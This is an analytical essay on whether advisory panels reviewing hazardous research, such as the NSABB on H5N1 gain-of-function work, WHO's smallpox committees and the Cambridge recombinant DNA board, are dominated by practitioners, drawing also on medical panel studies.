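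Dependence on NIH grants alone cannot explain the reversal, because board members also depended on them in November, when they unanimously opposed full publication of research NIH had funded. But NIH's wishes were clearer in March. Fauci had asked the board to reconsider, and he took part in its debate as a non-voting member.

The loss of the redaction option and the new information together seem enough to explain most of the reversal. One-sided presentations may also have contributed, and might have decided some votes on Fouchier's paper. The board's composition could still have affected how members responded, since a board with more security specialists or fewer NIH grantees might have heard the same briefings and kept its original position.

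### Geneva compared with the NSABB

At first sight, judging by the WHO meeting, specialists seem more permissive. A group of mostly flu researchers favoured publishing everything, while the more mixed US board, which included lawyers and biosafety experts, had unanimously opposed this. Osterholm complained that experts in Geneva also had laboratories doing the same type of work.

But the two groups had judged different evidence. The participants in Geneva had the authors' explanations and unpublished data, which the NSABB lacked in November. After the board heard much of the same material in March, it agreed with the Geneva group about Kawaoka's paper, and two-thirds of its members agreed about Fouchier's. At least part of the original disagreement therefore came from information or circumstances, not from who was in each group.

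A third of the board still objected to Fouchier's paper, perhaps because its membership was broader than that of the WHO meeting in Geneva, but the two groups are hard to compare. By March the board could also draw on revised manuscripts, a classified American briefing and a new federal policy. The meetings had different purposes too. WHO wanted to clarify the facts and settle urgent questions about managing the viruses, and it had an interest in keeping countries willing to share samples. It is also impossible to tell from the signatures on a joint letter how many people in Geneva had doubts.

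*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* later published Fouchier's. Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today's Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014) says that in April NIH had removed a provision for reviewing such research from the NSABB's charter, and links the change to the embarrassment the review had caused the agency. Ehrlich concluded that a presidential commission should replace the board. The commission would have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings and set its own agenda. An agency that had funded a study would have only a limited part in discussing it.

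## Who reviewed gain-of-function research for the US government from 2014 to 2023?

Between 2014 and 2016, the NSABB, the National Academies and a contractor called Gryphon Scientific reviewed gain-of-function research for the US government. From 2017, an anonymous committee in the health department judged individual projects, and the NSABB reviewed the rules again between 2020 and 2023. Few of the listed posts or biographies of the publicly named reviewers suggest that they worked on such experiments. But NIH, which funded most of the research, also commissioned Gryphon's study.

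### The dismissals of July 2014

NIH hardly used the board after the bird-flu decision of 2012. Reuters reported in August 2014 that the agency had called only one meeting in the two years since, although the charter required two a year. Osterholm, who had accused NIH of slanting the bird-flu meeting, said it had also scheduled three phone meetings for members who wanted to discuss how to weigh the benefits of gain-of-function experiments against the risk of an escape. He said NIH cancelled all three at the last minute and gave no reason. NIH did not comment on the calls, but said it had not needed the board to meet.

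In July 2014 NIH dismissed 11 of the 23 members, including Osterholm and Casadevall, by unexpected email. The dismissals came amid safety lapses at federal laboratories. A Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) laboratory had just exposed dozens of employees to possible anthrax infection, and news soon broke that the CDC had also shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. On 1 July six vials of smallpox virus had turned up in an unsecured storage room at NIH, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*.

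Republicans on a House committee asked NIH about its motives. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist and longtime critic of American biosafety policy, said NIH clearly meant to end review of gain-of-function research. A spokesman for the health department denied that NIH had sidelined the board and said the government often changes the membership and duties of its advisory bodies.

The 11 members had served for about nine years, and the board's latest charter limits terms to four years, so some turnover was overdue. That does not explain why NIH removed them all at once and without warning. Ebright's explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that, within three months, the government had stopped new funding for much of this research and asked the remade board to lead a review of it. But the White House ordered the review, so it is weak evidence of what NIH wanted in July.

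### The pause and the division of work

In July 2014 Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, helped bring together about 20 people, mostly academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted a moratorium on gain-of-function experiments, but others thought that too hostile to research, so the group settled on a statement calling for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, helped start a rival group, Scientists for Science, whose statement expressed confidence in existing safety standards. Hundreds of scientists signed each statement.

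In October the Obama administration paused new federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In December NIH let five of the affected flu and MERS studies resume.

The NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) describes how the government divided the review. The White House science office coordinated policy, and the NSABB wrote recommendations. One NSABB working group advised on how to study the risks and benefits, and a second evaluated them and drafted the advice. Gryphon carried out the study, which covered laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and possible benefits. Michael Selgelid, an ethicist at Monash University, wrote a separate ethical analysis. The National Academies held public symposia in December 2014 and March 2016 to gather other people's views.

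This arrangement partly separated the people who produced the evidence from the people who gave the advice. In the bird-flu case, the board had relied heavily on federal officials and the researchers whose papers were in dispute. Now it had a long outside analysis, although NIH had commissioned it and the board had set its framework.

### The Roberts-Relman letter

Two critics of the research, Richard Roberts and David Relman, objected to the arrangement in a letter to the board's chair, Samuel Stanley. Roberts was a Nobel laureate and chief scientific officer of New England Biolabs. Relman had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in 2012 and had since left the board. According to CIDRAP News' *Experts air concerns about federal gain-of-function review*, they called the board's members highly qualified in their own fields but apparently short of experience in formal risk assessment.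 They recommended making risk-assessment specialists an integral part of the process.

They also saw a conflict of interest, because NIH funded and oversaw the board, funded most gain-of-function research, and was to commission the study of the research's risks. They asked that everyone involved be open about potential conflicts and that the process be as transparent as possible, but they did not ask the government to move the review out of NIH.

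Supporters of the H5N1 experiments said the results could guide vaccine design, but in their letter Roberts and Relman also asked whether vaccine makers agreed. They thought the schedule was too rushed for a thorough assessment and feared that the public would have no further chance to comment.

The fear about public comment proved unfounded. The board held four public meetings between May 2015 and May 2016, and the Academies held their second symposium. The government also partly addressed the point about risk assessment. Gryphon's staff were professional risk analysts, and the Academies' planners included Baruch Fischhoff, a past president of the Society for Risk Analysis, and Charles Haas, an engineer who had specialised in microbial risk for more than 35 years. But none of these people voted on the board's recommendations. The conflict of interest remained, because NIH kept all three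 of its roles.

### The 2016 advice

On 24 May 2016 the board unanimously approved its report. Its central finding was that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried enough risk to need additional oversight. The board called this subset "gain-of-function research of concern" and defined it as experiments likely to create a pathogen that is both highly virulent and highly transmissible, with the potential to spread uncontrollably among people.

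Research that met the definition would need an extra multidisciplinary review before funding and would have to satisfy eight principles. These required, among other things, that the new pathogen be one that could arise in nature, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and that the laboratory be able to respond quickly to an accident. The board also wanted the rules to cover privately funded research, which was not subject to federal funding conditions.

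The board accepted that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits would not justify their risks. Its working group considered banning particular kinds of experiment but decided against it. The group thought the government could generally fund even research of concern, with proper review and the right laboratory precautions.

This advice was stricter than the rules before October 2014, since it added a review and extended it to private laboratories. But it was more permissive than the funding pause in effect when the report was written, because adopting it would let paused research start again. At the end of the meeting, Stanley urged the government to lift the pause as quickly as possible. He worried that it was discouraging young researchers from entering the field.

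Three Gryphon employees commented on the draft as members of the public. Rocco Casagrande said it did not necessarily fit the firm's findings on experiments that help a pathogen evade immunity. The board's definition covered transmissibility and virulence but did not mention immunity. Corey Meyer thought the definition might be too broad and could include harmless changes, such as adding a fluorescent marker to the SARS virus. According to the summary, the board discussed Meyer's point and clarified that it meant only pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The summary does not mention any discussion of Casagrande's objection.

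The board also deleted "external" from its recommendation for an "external advisory body" to monitor the policy, because members noticed that the word could mean a body completely outside the federal government. They kept a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, like the NSABB itself, as an example of such a body.

### The anonymous committee

The government ended the pause in 2017. From then on, a committee in the health department reviewed proposed experiments that might create an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. The department kept the members' names secret, so nobody outside the government can tell how many were virologists. This makes the committee that decided on experiments the hardest of the panels to check for dominance by practitioners.

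One applicant anonymously described the process to Undark. In February 2022 the applicant's team asked NIH for money to study why certain mutations helped the Covid-19 virus spread. They planned to use a weakened version of the original Wuhan strain and did not think the project needed special review, but NIH overruled them. After more than a year of exchanges with officials, the team submitted its final documents in January 2024. In July the committee rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

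Critics of the research complained that the committee reviewed too little of it. Work that contributed to vaccine development or came from monitoring viruses in nature was exempt, according to *Virologists push back on more regulation of viruses made more lethal* by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for greater disclosure about this research. The account also describes a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit, for work that swapped spike proteins between coronaviruses. NIH did not treat the work as gain-of-function research, but it required EcoHealth to report any virus that became more than ten times as pathogenic. Biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz called this requirement a "tacit admission" that NIH had expected enhancement.

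Both sides' complaints can be true, because a committee can be slow and strict with the few proposals it receives while others never reach it. In both cases, the agency that would fund the project made the important first decision about whether it needed special review.

### The second review

In January 2020 the government asked the NSABB to review the rules again, but the board soon suspended its work so that members could respond to Covid-19. When it reconvened in February 2022, officials widened its assignment to cover both enhanced pathogens and dual-use research in general. As NIH described it, the board was to consider whether the rules for enhanced pathogens should extend to unmodified ones and to experiments on transmission in animals.

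NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) show that some people who did not do the research also wanted to protect it. Kenneth Bernard, a retired public health officer and former White House biodefence adviser, did not want recommendations that would put the United States at a competitive disadvantage. Rachel Levinson, a university research administrator, warned against deterring students from valuable fields. Mark Denison, a professor of paediatrics and microbiology, thought the existing policy was inadequate but cautioned against rules that would slow the response to a public health emergency. Alex London, an ethicist, wanted the public to have credible assurance that the social value of permitted research justified its risks.

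Pamela Silver, a biochemist, asked whether the board would examine how officials had approved particular grants. Gerald Parker, the chair, replied that it would look at the policies as a whole. The board would therefore judge the review system without checking for itself whether the system had made good decisions.

Leaders of scientific societies opposed tighter rules at a public meeting that NIH and the White House science office held in 2022. Felicia Goodrum, the president of the American Society for Virology, argued that nobody could predict a virus's behaviour well enough to sort experiments neatly into risky and safe ones. She said further regulation risked "tying two hands behind our backs" when trying to anticipate pandemics. Stefano Bertuzzi, who led the American Society for Microbiology, conceded that laboratories could report to Congress more often but thought the rules were otherwise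 sufficient. Kanta Subbarao, the director of a World Health Organization influenza centre, defended the exemptions for vaccine and surveillance work.

Tom Inglesby, who ran Covid testing policy at the White House, disagreed. He wanted researchers to explain why no safer method would do, and thought some experiments should never be conducted. According to U.S. Right to Know, members of the public who spoke were also much more sceptical than the life scientists. Some of these sceptics were scientists, including Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

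The board met in January 2023 and published its *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* in March. Early that year, dozens of virologists, including Goodrum, published a commentary in the *Journal of Virology*. They mainly criticized congressional hearings, which they said could feed an "anti-science, fear-based movement", and bills that might weaken the country's response to future viruses.

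The government's next policy, in May 2024, expanded the kinds of experiments that required outside review and the duty to report safety breaches, roughly the opposite of what the societies had asked for in 2022. The board may not deserve the credit, since the White House wrote the policy and had other sources of advice. But a review system run for the benefit of virologists would probably have produced a policy closer to what they wanted.

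Practitioners' position also shifted once Congress began to consider stricter rules. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to give an independent board, appointed by the president, a veto over federally funded gain-of-function research. The American Society for Microbiology opposed the bill, and its director of federal affairs asked what it would add when agencies were already carrying out the new White House guidance. A field may accept tighter rules from its funder to avoid even stricter ones from Congress.

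### Who sat on the panels

The table below sorts each panel's members into four groups by their listed posts or, for the Academies, their published biographies. The first group is people who work on enhanced pathogens, which here means that their listing describes research on how influenza or SARS-like viruses cross into new hosts, or on rebuilding or altering such viruses. This group can include people who don't do gain-of-function experiments. The second group is other life scientists, the third is people in biosafety and public health, and the fourth is people whose posts are outside the life sciences.

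| Panel | Works on enhanced pathogens | Other life scientist | Biosafety or public health | Outside the life sciences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academies planners, December 2014 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Academies planners, March 2016 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| NSABB, February 2022 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| NSABB, September 2026 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The 2016 NSABB is missing because the summary of its May meeting names only three voting members: Stanley, Kanabrocki and Patrick Fitch of the Battelle National Biodefense Institute. Three people are too few to represent the board, and those who speak at a meeting may not be typical of those who attend.

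The zeros for the NSABB are minimums, since a job title does not show what experiments someone does. But even if all seven "other life scientists" in 2022 had enhanced pathogens, they would have held fewer than half of the 16 seats. Some of the classifications are debatable. Parker, for example, was a veterinarian with a post in public health, and one of the seven life scientists was a retired vaccine executive. Practitioners held a majority in 2022 only under the broad definition, which includes everyone whose life-science work the rules would affect, even people who would never handle an enhanced virus. About 12 of the 16 members met that definition.

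The two people in the first column were Ralph Baric and Robert Webster, whose biographies are in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015). Baric studied how coronaviruses cross between species and rebuilt their genomes in the laboratory, with support from several NIH grants. Webster studied the origins of pandemic flu strains and had served on the NIH panel that in 2006 called for experiments on how bird flu spreads. His biography does not describe him as enhancing viruses, so a stricter rule would leave only Baric in the column. John Skehel, who studied how flu viruses attach to cells and enter them, might be added under a looser rule.

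The National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) does not list Baric or Webster among the planners of the second symposium and gives no reason for the change. Eight of the original 12 planners stayed, and an infectious disease researcher and a law professor joined them. The planners did not recommend a policy, but they could influence who spoke and on what. That made the first committee an odd place for a researcher whose field had just lost access to new funding, although a useful discussion of the experiments would have been hard to hold without someone who understood them as well as he did.

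All five members of the NSABB in September 2026 were already on the board in February 2022. Terms last up to four years, so unless the health secretary reappointed them, their terms have expired and they remain only because the charter lets members stay until successors arrive.

The board's charter was due for renewal in April 2026, but no renewal notice has been found in the Federal Register. NIH announced the 2018 renewal there 12 days in advance (*Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal*, 2018). The missing notice does not prove that NIH let the charter lapse, but the board's shrinking membership suggests that it did.

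### How the Academies choose their panels

The National Academies are a private body chartered by Congress, and their committees follow slightly different rules from the NSABB. Under conditions Congress set in 1997, a federal agency may not use a committee's advice if a member has a relevant conflict of interest, unless the Academies have promptly and publicly disclosed the conflict and judged it unavoidable. The Academies must also judge the committee to be fairly balanced.

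*Conflicts of interest among committee members* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017) describes how the Academies vet committee members. Each nominee fills in a confidential form about investments, research funding, patents, consulting and public statements on the subject. The public can comment on the proposed membership, but the Academies do not release the comments. The committee remains provisional until its first meeting, where members discuss one another's conflicts and the balance of the group. The chair of the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, makes the final decision.

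Members list only their current interests on the form, and the Academies disregard investments of up to $10,000. The Academies treat a fixed public position on the question as a potential source of bias, but not ordinarily as a conflict of interest. The form does at least cover opinions, unlike the federal ethics form. But the system relies on colleagues to challenge one another at their first meeting, and Krimsky and Schwab point out that they may be reluctant to do so then.

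### The genetically engineered crops panel

Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University professor, and Tim Schwab, of the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, tested the system on the 20-member committee that wrote a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops. The Academies had said in the report that the committee identified no conflicts of interest among its members. Krimsky and Schwab searched journal disclosures, CVs, news articles and patent records for financial interests since 2012. They counted patents on engineered crops or the methods of making them, and ties to companies with a stake in such crops through shares, advisory posts, research funding, employment or consulting.

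They found ten such interests among six of the 20 members. Five members had received research funding from companies, and five held patents or had applied for them. For five of the six members, the interest seemed current enough to meet the Academies' own standard. All ten interests favoured genetic engineering. They also noted that Monsanto, DuPont and Dow had each given the Academies up to $5 million.

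The study probably missed some interests, because it used only public records, which don't show members' investments or most of their grants. It may also have overstated the importance of others. Some of the patents belonged to universities or research foundations, and a member named on an old patent does not necessarily earn anything from it.

The Academies defended the report in a statement the day after publication (National Academies, 2017), which the Genetic Literacy Project (2017) reposted. They said the committee had reviewed about 1,000 publications, held three public meetings and 15 webinars, and documented who had funded hundreds of its sources. They called the criticism unfair and said all members had complied with a "stringent, well-defined, and transparent" conflict-of-interest policy. But members could comply fully with the policy and still hold patents, because the Academies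 decide which interests count as conflicts.

The following month the Academies changed course and decided to note potential financial conflicts in their published reports. James Hinchman of the National Research Council said the idea had "gained more and more traction" in the previous couple of years, according to an article carried by GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food. The crops committee denied that claims about its members had prompted the change. In a letter to the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, which appears in the Genetic Literacy Project's *National Academies of Sciences rebuke claim 2016 GMO crops report 'tainted'*, the committee accused the newspaper of relying on one article and ignoring a larger body of contrary evidence.

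Krimsky and Schwab found that the six members supplied all of the committee's expertise in plant biotechnology, molecular biology, plant breeding, weed science and food science. Excluding them would have left 14 people with no specialist in how to make engineered crops, but because the six were the only specialists in these fields, nobody else on the committee could easily check their technical judgements. Krimsky and Schwab did not test whether the six made the report more favourable to engineered crops.

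The same method would have found far fewer conflicts of interest in gain-of-function research. Krimsky and Schwab counted research money only if it came from a company, and most of the money for gain-of-function work came from NIH. A virologist could depend on federal grants for a whole career and still have no conflict by their criteria.

### Does the evidence fit capture?

The membership lists do not support the simplest claim of capture, which is that gain-of-function researchers took over the bodies meant to judge them and used them to protect their work. Only two people, both among the 12 planners of the first symposium, had posts or biographies that identify them as working on enhanced pathogens. Others may have done such work without its showing in a job title, but even if all the other life scientists in the table did, no panel would have had a majority of such researchers. The panels'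 advice does not fit the claim well either. In 2016 the board unanimously recommended a new layer of review, and asked the government to extend oversight to private laboratories that it had no power over as a funder.

A more careful version of the claim centres on NIH, which could cancel the board's meetings, dismiss its members, choose its staff and decide which grants needed special review. NIH used all of these powers. Its assignments to the board also assumed that the research had benefits worth preserving. Carrie Wolinetz, who once headed the NIH office that administers the board, told the Senate that the dual-use policy "was never designed to stop experiments" (Wolinetz 2024, *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*). She recalled that most of the debate had been about whether to publish the methods, since there was overwhelming agreement that the work itself was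 important.

Agreement of that kind would make a panel permissive even if none of its members enhanced viruses. In 2022, Bernard and Levinson raised concerns that one might have expected from a virologist. They may have picked up these concerns from colleagues in research and government, or they may have been right about the drawbacks of regulation.

The two rounds of tightening are also weaker evidence of the board's independence than they seem. The first followed the laboratory accidents of 2014, and the second followed Covid-19 and the suspicion that it had come from a laboratory. A board that favoured researchers might still have recommended some restrictions after these events, if only to avoid a ban. Casagrande's comment on immune evasion is the closest thing in the 2016 review to a second opinion on the same evidence from someone with less at stake, and it concerns only one point in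 the report.

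## Have differently composed panels reached different answers on the same hazard?

In at least two cases, panels of outsiders have been slightly stricter than panels of practitioners. Independent experts saw less need to keep the live smallpox virus than smallpox specialists did. A panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, allowed genetic experiments that a committee of scientists had already approved, but added conditions.

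### The two smallpox panels

Smallpox no longer infects anyone, but two laboratories still hold variola, the virus that causes it. One is at the CDC in Atlanta and the other is Vector, a Russian state centre near Novosibirsk. In 1994 a WHO committee on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and monkeypox, recommended destroying all the stocks. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member countries vote, agreed in 1996 and set 1999 as the date for destruction, according to *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*.

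In 1999 the World Health Assembly postponed destruction of the remaining smallpox virus stocks until 2002 at the latest to allow more research. The new Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research had 16 members and ten advisers, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000). The committee said at first that the research must not go beyond the end of 2002. WHO reported that by December 2001 the committee had found that the work would not be finished in time and had named more research that needed live virus. In 2018 it was still assessing ten continuing projects.

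A more recent WHO roster includes members from every WHO region and representatives of both repositories. In *Smallpox*, Hammond (2014) wrote that smallpox laboratories were heavily represented on the committee and that its procedures were less open than the independent group's. He was writing for Third World Network, which wanted the virus destroyed.

The independent group was set up as part of a review that the Assembly requested in 2007. According to WHO's *Advisory Group of Independent Experts to review the smallpox research programme (AGIES)* (2010), the Advisory Committee decided that scientists it endorsed would first review the research. The independent experts then judged that review. The ten experts came from India, Oman, Brazil, China, Thailand, South Africa, Kenya, Australia, Germany and Canada, none of which held the virus. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, a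 briefing from another group that favours destruction, describes the ten as public health experts.

The table shows whether each panel thought each use still required live variola. The 2010 columns are based on CIDRAP News' *Experts* (2011), and the last column on People's Health Movement.

| Use | Advisory Committee's review, 2010 | Independent experts, 2010 | Both panels, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
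| Vaccines | Related viruses would do for animal tests, but tests with variola would increase confidence | Needed only to satisfy regulators | Neither saw a need |
| Diagnostic tests | Possibly needed for regulatory approval | Not needed | Neither saw a need |
| Antiviral drugs | Needed, including for tests in monkeys | Reasonable for tests in cell cultures, but animal tests should use related viruses | A bare majority of the Advisory Committee saw a need; the independent experts did not |

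In 2010 the independent experts were stricter on all three uses, although they did not call for the virus to be destroyed immediately. They thought the "only compelling scientific and public health reason" to keep it was to meet drug and vaccine regulations, and they wanted researchers and regulators to agree on other ways to test the products.

The panels disagreed more about how much evidence was enough than about the biology. The independent experts said that infecting monkeys with variola produced a disease unlike human smallpox. Grant McFadden, a poxvirus researcher, said much the same in Scientific American's *World Health Organization to Decide Fate of Smallpox Stocks*. But in their review, the specialists still wanted the extra assurance of tests with the real virus, while the independent experts thought regulators should relax their demands because nobody catches smallpox any more.

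Later events supported the independent experts' view of the monkey tests. The 2010 review had claimed that only tests in animals infected with variola could show that the drugs worked. WHO reported that, by October 2014, two antivirals needed no further animal work with live variola for US regulatory review. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved one of them, tecovirimat, relying on tests in animals infected with related viruses. But nobody can test the drug on people with smallpox, so the specialists had some reason to want more direct evidence.

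### How the specialists voted in 2013

By 2013 the Advisory Committee had come to agree with the independent experts on everything except antivirals. People's Health Movement says that four of the 15 people at the committee's September meeting were from the United States, and that without this "outsized representation" the committee would have voted for destruction on every question.

If all 15 members voted, a bare majority was eight to seven, and removing the four Americans would have reversed the result only if at least three of them had voted to keep the virus. They may well have, since their government wanted to keep it, but the briefing does not give individual votes.

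The interests of smallpox researchers are also hard to separate from those of the two governments. Hammond (2011), in *Maintaining Clarity about Smallpox Research and an Essential Public Health Purpose*, pointed out that every chapter of the 2010 review had an author affiliated with the American or Russian ministries that ran the repositories. These authors may have wanted to protect their research, their government's policy or both. In 2011 the US health secretary cited WHO's review as proof that more research was necessary.

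Poxvirus researchers from other countries might help to separate the two interests, but they disagreed with each other. Geoffrey Smith of Cambridge University, who chaired the Advisory Committee, told The Independent in 2014 that he personally favoured destroying the virus, although Britain supported the American position at that year's Assembly. Clarissa Damaso of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro took the opposite view and, with McFadden and Inger Damon, who worked on poxviruses at the CDC, argued for more research with live virus. In *Are We There Yet?* (Damon, Damaso and McFadden, 2014), they called for better diagnostic tests, more drugs in case the virus became resistant, and basic research into why variola infects only people.

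Their article is also evidence against bias as a simple explanation. They report that most members of both groups had become more supportive of ending live-virus research, and they complain that WHO's approved agenda had left less and less room for basic research. A committee that existed only to protect smallpox laboratories would probably not have allowed that. A specialist committee also made the 1994 recommendation to destroy the stocks.

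The Advisory Committee was more permissive on individual projects. People's Health Movement complained in 2012 that the committee had found existing diagnostic tests good enough, but then let American researchers develop more with live virus. The committee also approved a CDC study to develop a mouse model of variola infection, although the independent experts had advised in 2010 that animal research should concentrate on related viruses. *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021) introduced the study to readers because such work was controversial.

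Genetic engineering of the virus was also disputed. In 2003 the committee referred the question to two other WHO bodies, according to its meeting report (WHO 2004). People's Health Movement says that the committee had approved such experiments by 2005, under American pressure, and that WHO's director-general then reversed the decision.

The smallpox panels are a better test of membership than the WHO and NSABB meetings on H5N1, because in 2010 both panels worked from the same body of research. Specialists had written the review, but the outsiders who read it still reached a stricter conclusion than the specialists did. The panels also had different jobs, however. The Advisory Committee supervised a continuing research programme, while the independent experts had no programme to run. A body that supervises research has a reason to find the work unfinished, even if none of its members does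 the research. The comparison therefore suggests that the specialists were somewhat more lenient, but it cannot show how much of that came from their profession.

### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join genes from different organisms and often insert them into bacteria. NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974 to advise on the risks and help write safety rules. Nearly all the early members were scientists, and several used the technique themselves.

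NIH's June 1976 guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning genes for potent toxins. They assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment, P1 to P4, and required specially weakened bacteria for some of the riskier work.

That summer Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, and some of its own biologists objected. Cambridge's city council asked for a pause in P3 and P4 experiments, and the city appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise whether the work should go ahead. The board's eight members were all residents who did not do recombinant DNA research. They included a heating-oil dealer, a structural engineer, a nurse, a physician and Sheldon Krimsky. Four decades later, Krimsky co-wrote the study of conflicts on the engineered crops panel.

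The board spent more than 100 hours on the question and heard scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting P3 research proceed, with conditions beyond those in the federal guidelines.

| Subject | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | Cambridge board, January 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| P3 experiments | Allowed | Allowed |
| Specially weakened bacteria at P3 | Required for some experiments | Required for all experiments |
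| Each institution's safety committee | Chosen by the institution | Must include a laboratory technician and a community representative acceptable to the city |
| Who must comply | Researchers at institutions with NIH funding for the work | Everyone doing such research in the city |

The board also wanted laboratories to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and to check workers' intestines for escaped bacteria. The city council made the main conditions law in February 1977.

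The residents allowed the work even though they lived near the proposed laboratory, had little to gain from it personally and had heard prominent scientists call it dangerous. Their decision is evidence that outsiders will not necessarily block research that frightens them. Most of what they added concerned supervision, which suggests that they broadly accepted the NIH committee's view of the biology but were less willing than the committee to let institutions supervise themselves.

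The comparison is weak evidence about whether the scientists had been too lenient. The board started from finished federal rules, which NIH-funded laboratories had to follow whatever Cambridge decided. Even a board of molecular biologists could therefore only have matched those rules or usefully added to them. The NIH committee was also advising on rules for laboratories nationwide, while the board was considering one crowded city, where extra precautions might have made sense to anyone.

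### Did public members slow the relaxation of the rules?

In December 1978 Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, enlarged the NIH committee to 25 members. He required at least a fifth of them to have expertise in areas such as law, public attitudes, public health or the environment. Krimsky was one of the new members.

NIH loosened its guidelines when the committee's membership changed, after two and a half years without doing so. The revision that Califano approved along with the new membership exempted many experiments and lowered the containment required for others. In 1979 the enlarged committee recommended exempting most work with a standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. NIH's director was more cautious. In January 1980 he moved the experiments to the lowest containment level but still required researchers to register them with their institution's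 safety committee. NIH relaxed the rules further in the early 1980s.

This sequence is only weak evidence that public members made no difference. They were a minority, so they could not have stopped the scientists alone. The evidence about the hazard was also changing. Researchers had worked with recombinant bacteria for several years without any known outbreak, and in 1979 NIH scientists reported that a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious when bacteria carried its DNA. Companies and universities were also keen to use the technique. Without the public members, the committee might have relaxed the rules faster.

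The closest thing to a test came when two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee rejected this in February 1982 but agreed to simplify and loosen the guidelines. The public members may have helped defeat the proposal, but scientists held most of the seats, so many of the scientists must also have wanted to keep the guidelines compulsory.

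## What do panel experiments and voting records show?

The comparisons of panels on smallpox and recombinant DNA were hard to interpret, partly because the panels had different jobs. Comparisons in medicine are easier to interpret. Since the 1980s, researchers have asked panels of doctors from different specialties to rate the same treatments. Transcripts from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show how its outside advisers voted on new drugs and which advisers disclosed ties to drug companies.

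Doctors generally rate a procedure more highly if they perform it themselves. Advisers whose only financial tie is to the company seeking approval are somewhat more likely to vote for its drug. But in a study of 76 committee votes, removing every member with a tie would not have changed any outcome.

### How a RAND panel works

RAND, an American research institute, developed its appropriateness method to decide when a medical procedure does more good than harm. Staff review the research and list the situations in which a doctor might consider the procedure, separating patients by symptoms, test results and other risks. One list for carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed neck artery to prevent strokes, had 864 entries. Panellists rate the procedure in each situation from 1 (harm far exceeds benefit) to 9 (benefit far exceeds harm). They rate alone, meet to discuss the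 results, and then rate again.

According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, the usual panel has five academics and four practising clinicians, and RAND tries to keep any one specialty from dominating it. A median rating of 7 to 9 makes a situation appropriate, 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate, and anything in between is uncertain. Some panels also require agreement. Under the method's manual, as reported in *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations*, a panel of eight to ten people agrees if no more than two of them rate outside the three-point band that contains the median. That study classed any item without agreement as uncertain, whatever its median.

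If every surgeon rated a certain situation 8 and every neurologist rated it 4, a panel of seven surgeons and two neurologists would find the operation appropriate. Replacing one surgeon with a third neurologist would leave the median at 8 but put three members outside the band, which would change the verdict to uncertain. The agreement rule therefore lets a third of the panel block a favourable rating. Most hazard panels have no such rule. Under a similar rule, the NSABB's 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's bird-flu paper would not have counted as agreement.

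Researchers applied the 864 carotid ratings to the records of 1,302 Medicare patients who had the operation in 1981. By the panel's standards, 35% had it for appropriate reasons and 32% for inappropriate ones. A panel that rated the operation more favorably would have found fewer inappropriate cases in the same records.

### Changing who does the rating

The simplest experiment gives the same task to a panel of practitioners and a mixed panel. Leape and colleagues did this for carotid surgery in 1992, and the all-surgeon panel was more favourable to operating than the panel with several specialties.

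*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) makes a similar comparison between two panels that RAND convened in 1990 and 1991 on spinal manipulation as a treatment for low back pain. One panel had both medical doctors and chiropractors, and the other had only chiropractors. The all-chiropractor panel considered manipulation appropriate in more situations.

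Kahan and colleagues (1996) compared the individual members of mixed panels. Doctors who performed a procedure tended to rate it higher than primary care doctors did. Hutchings and Raine reported the same general tendency in their 2006 systematic review of formal consensus methods in health care.

A mixed panel's overall rating can hide this kind of division. In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (1997), Herrin, Etchason and colleagues studied a nine-member panel from several specialties that rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. The panel's ratings differed markedly from the advice of vascular surgeons' professional societies. Herrin and colleagues traced the gap to disagreements between well-defined groups of doctors on the panel, which the summary ratings had hidden.

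These studies avoid the main problem with comparing the WHO's bird-flu meeting and the NSABB. RAND gives its panellists a prepared review of the research and a fixed list to rate, so differences in evidence are less likely to explain differences in the results. But the carotid and back-pain studies each had only one panel of each type. Nine other chiropractors might have given different ratings, especially since one persuasive member can influence the rest during discussion. Kahan's comparison of individuals is less affected by one unusual panel.

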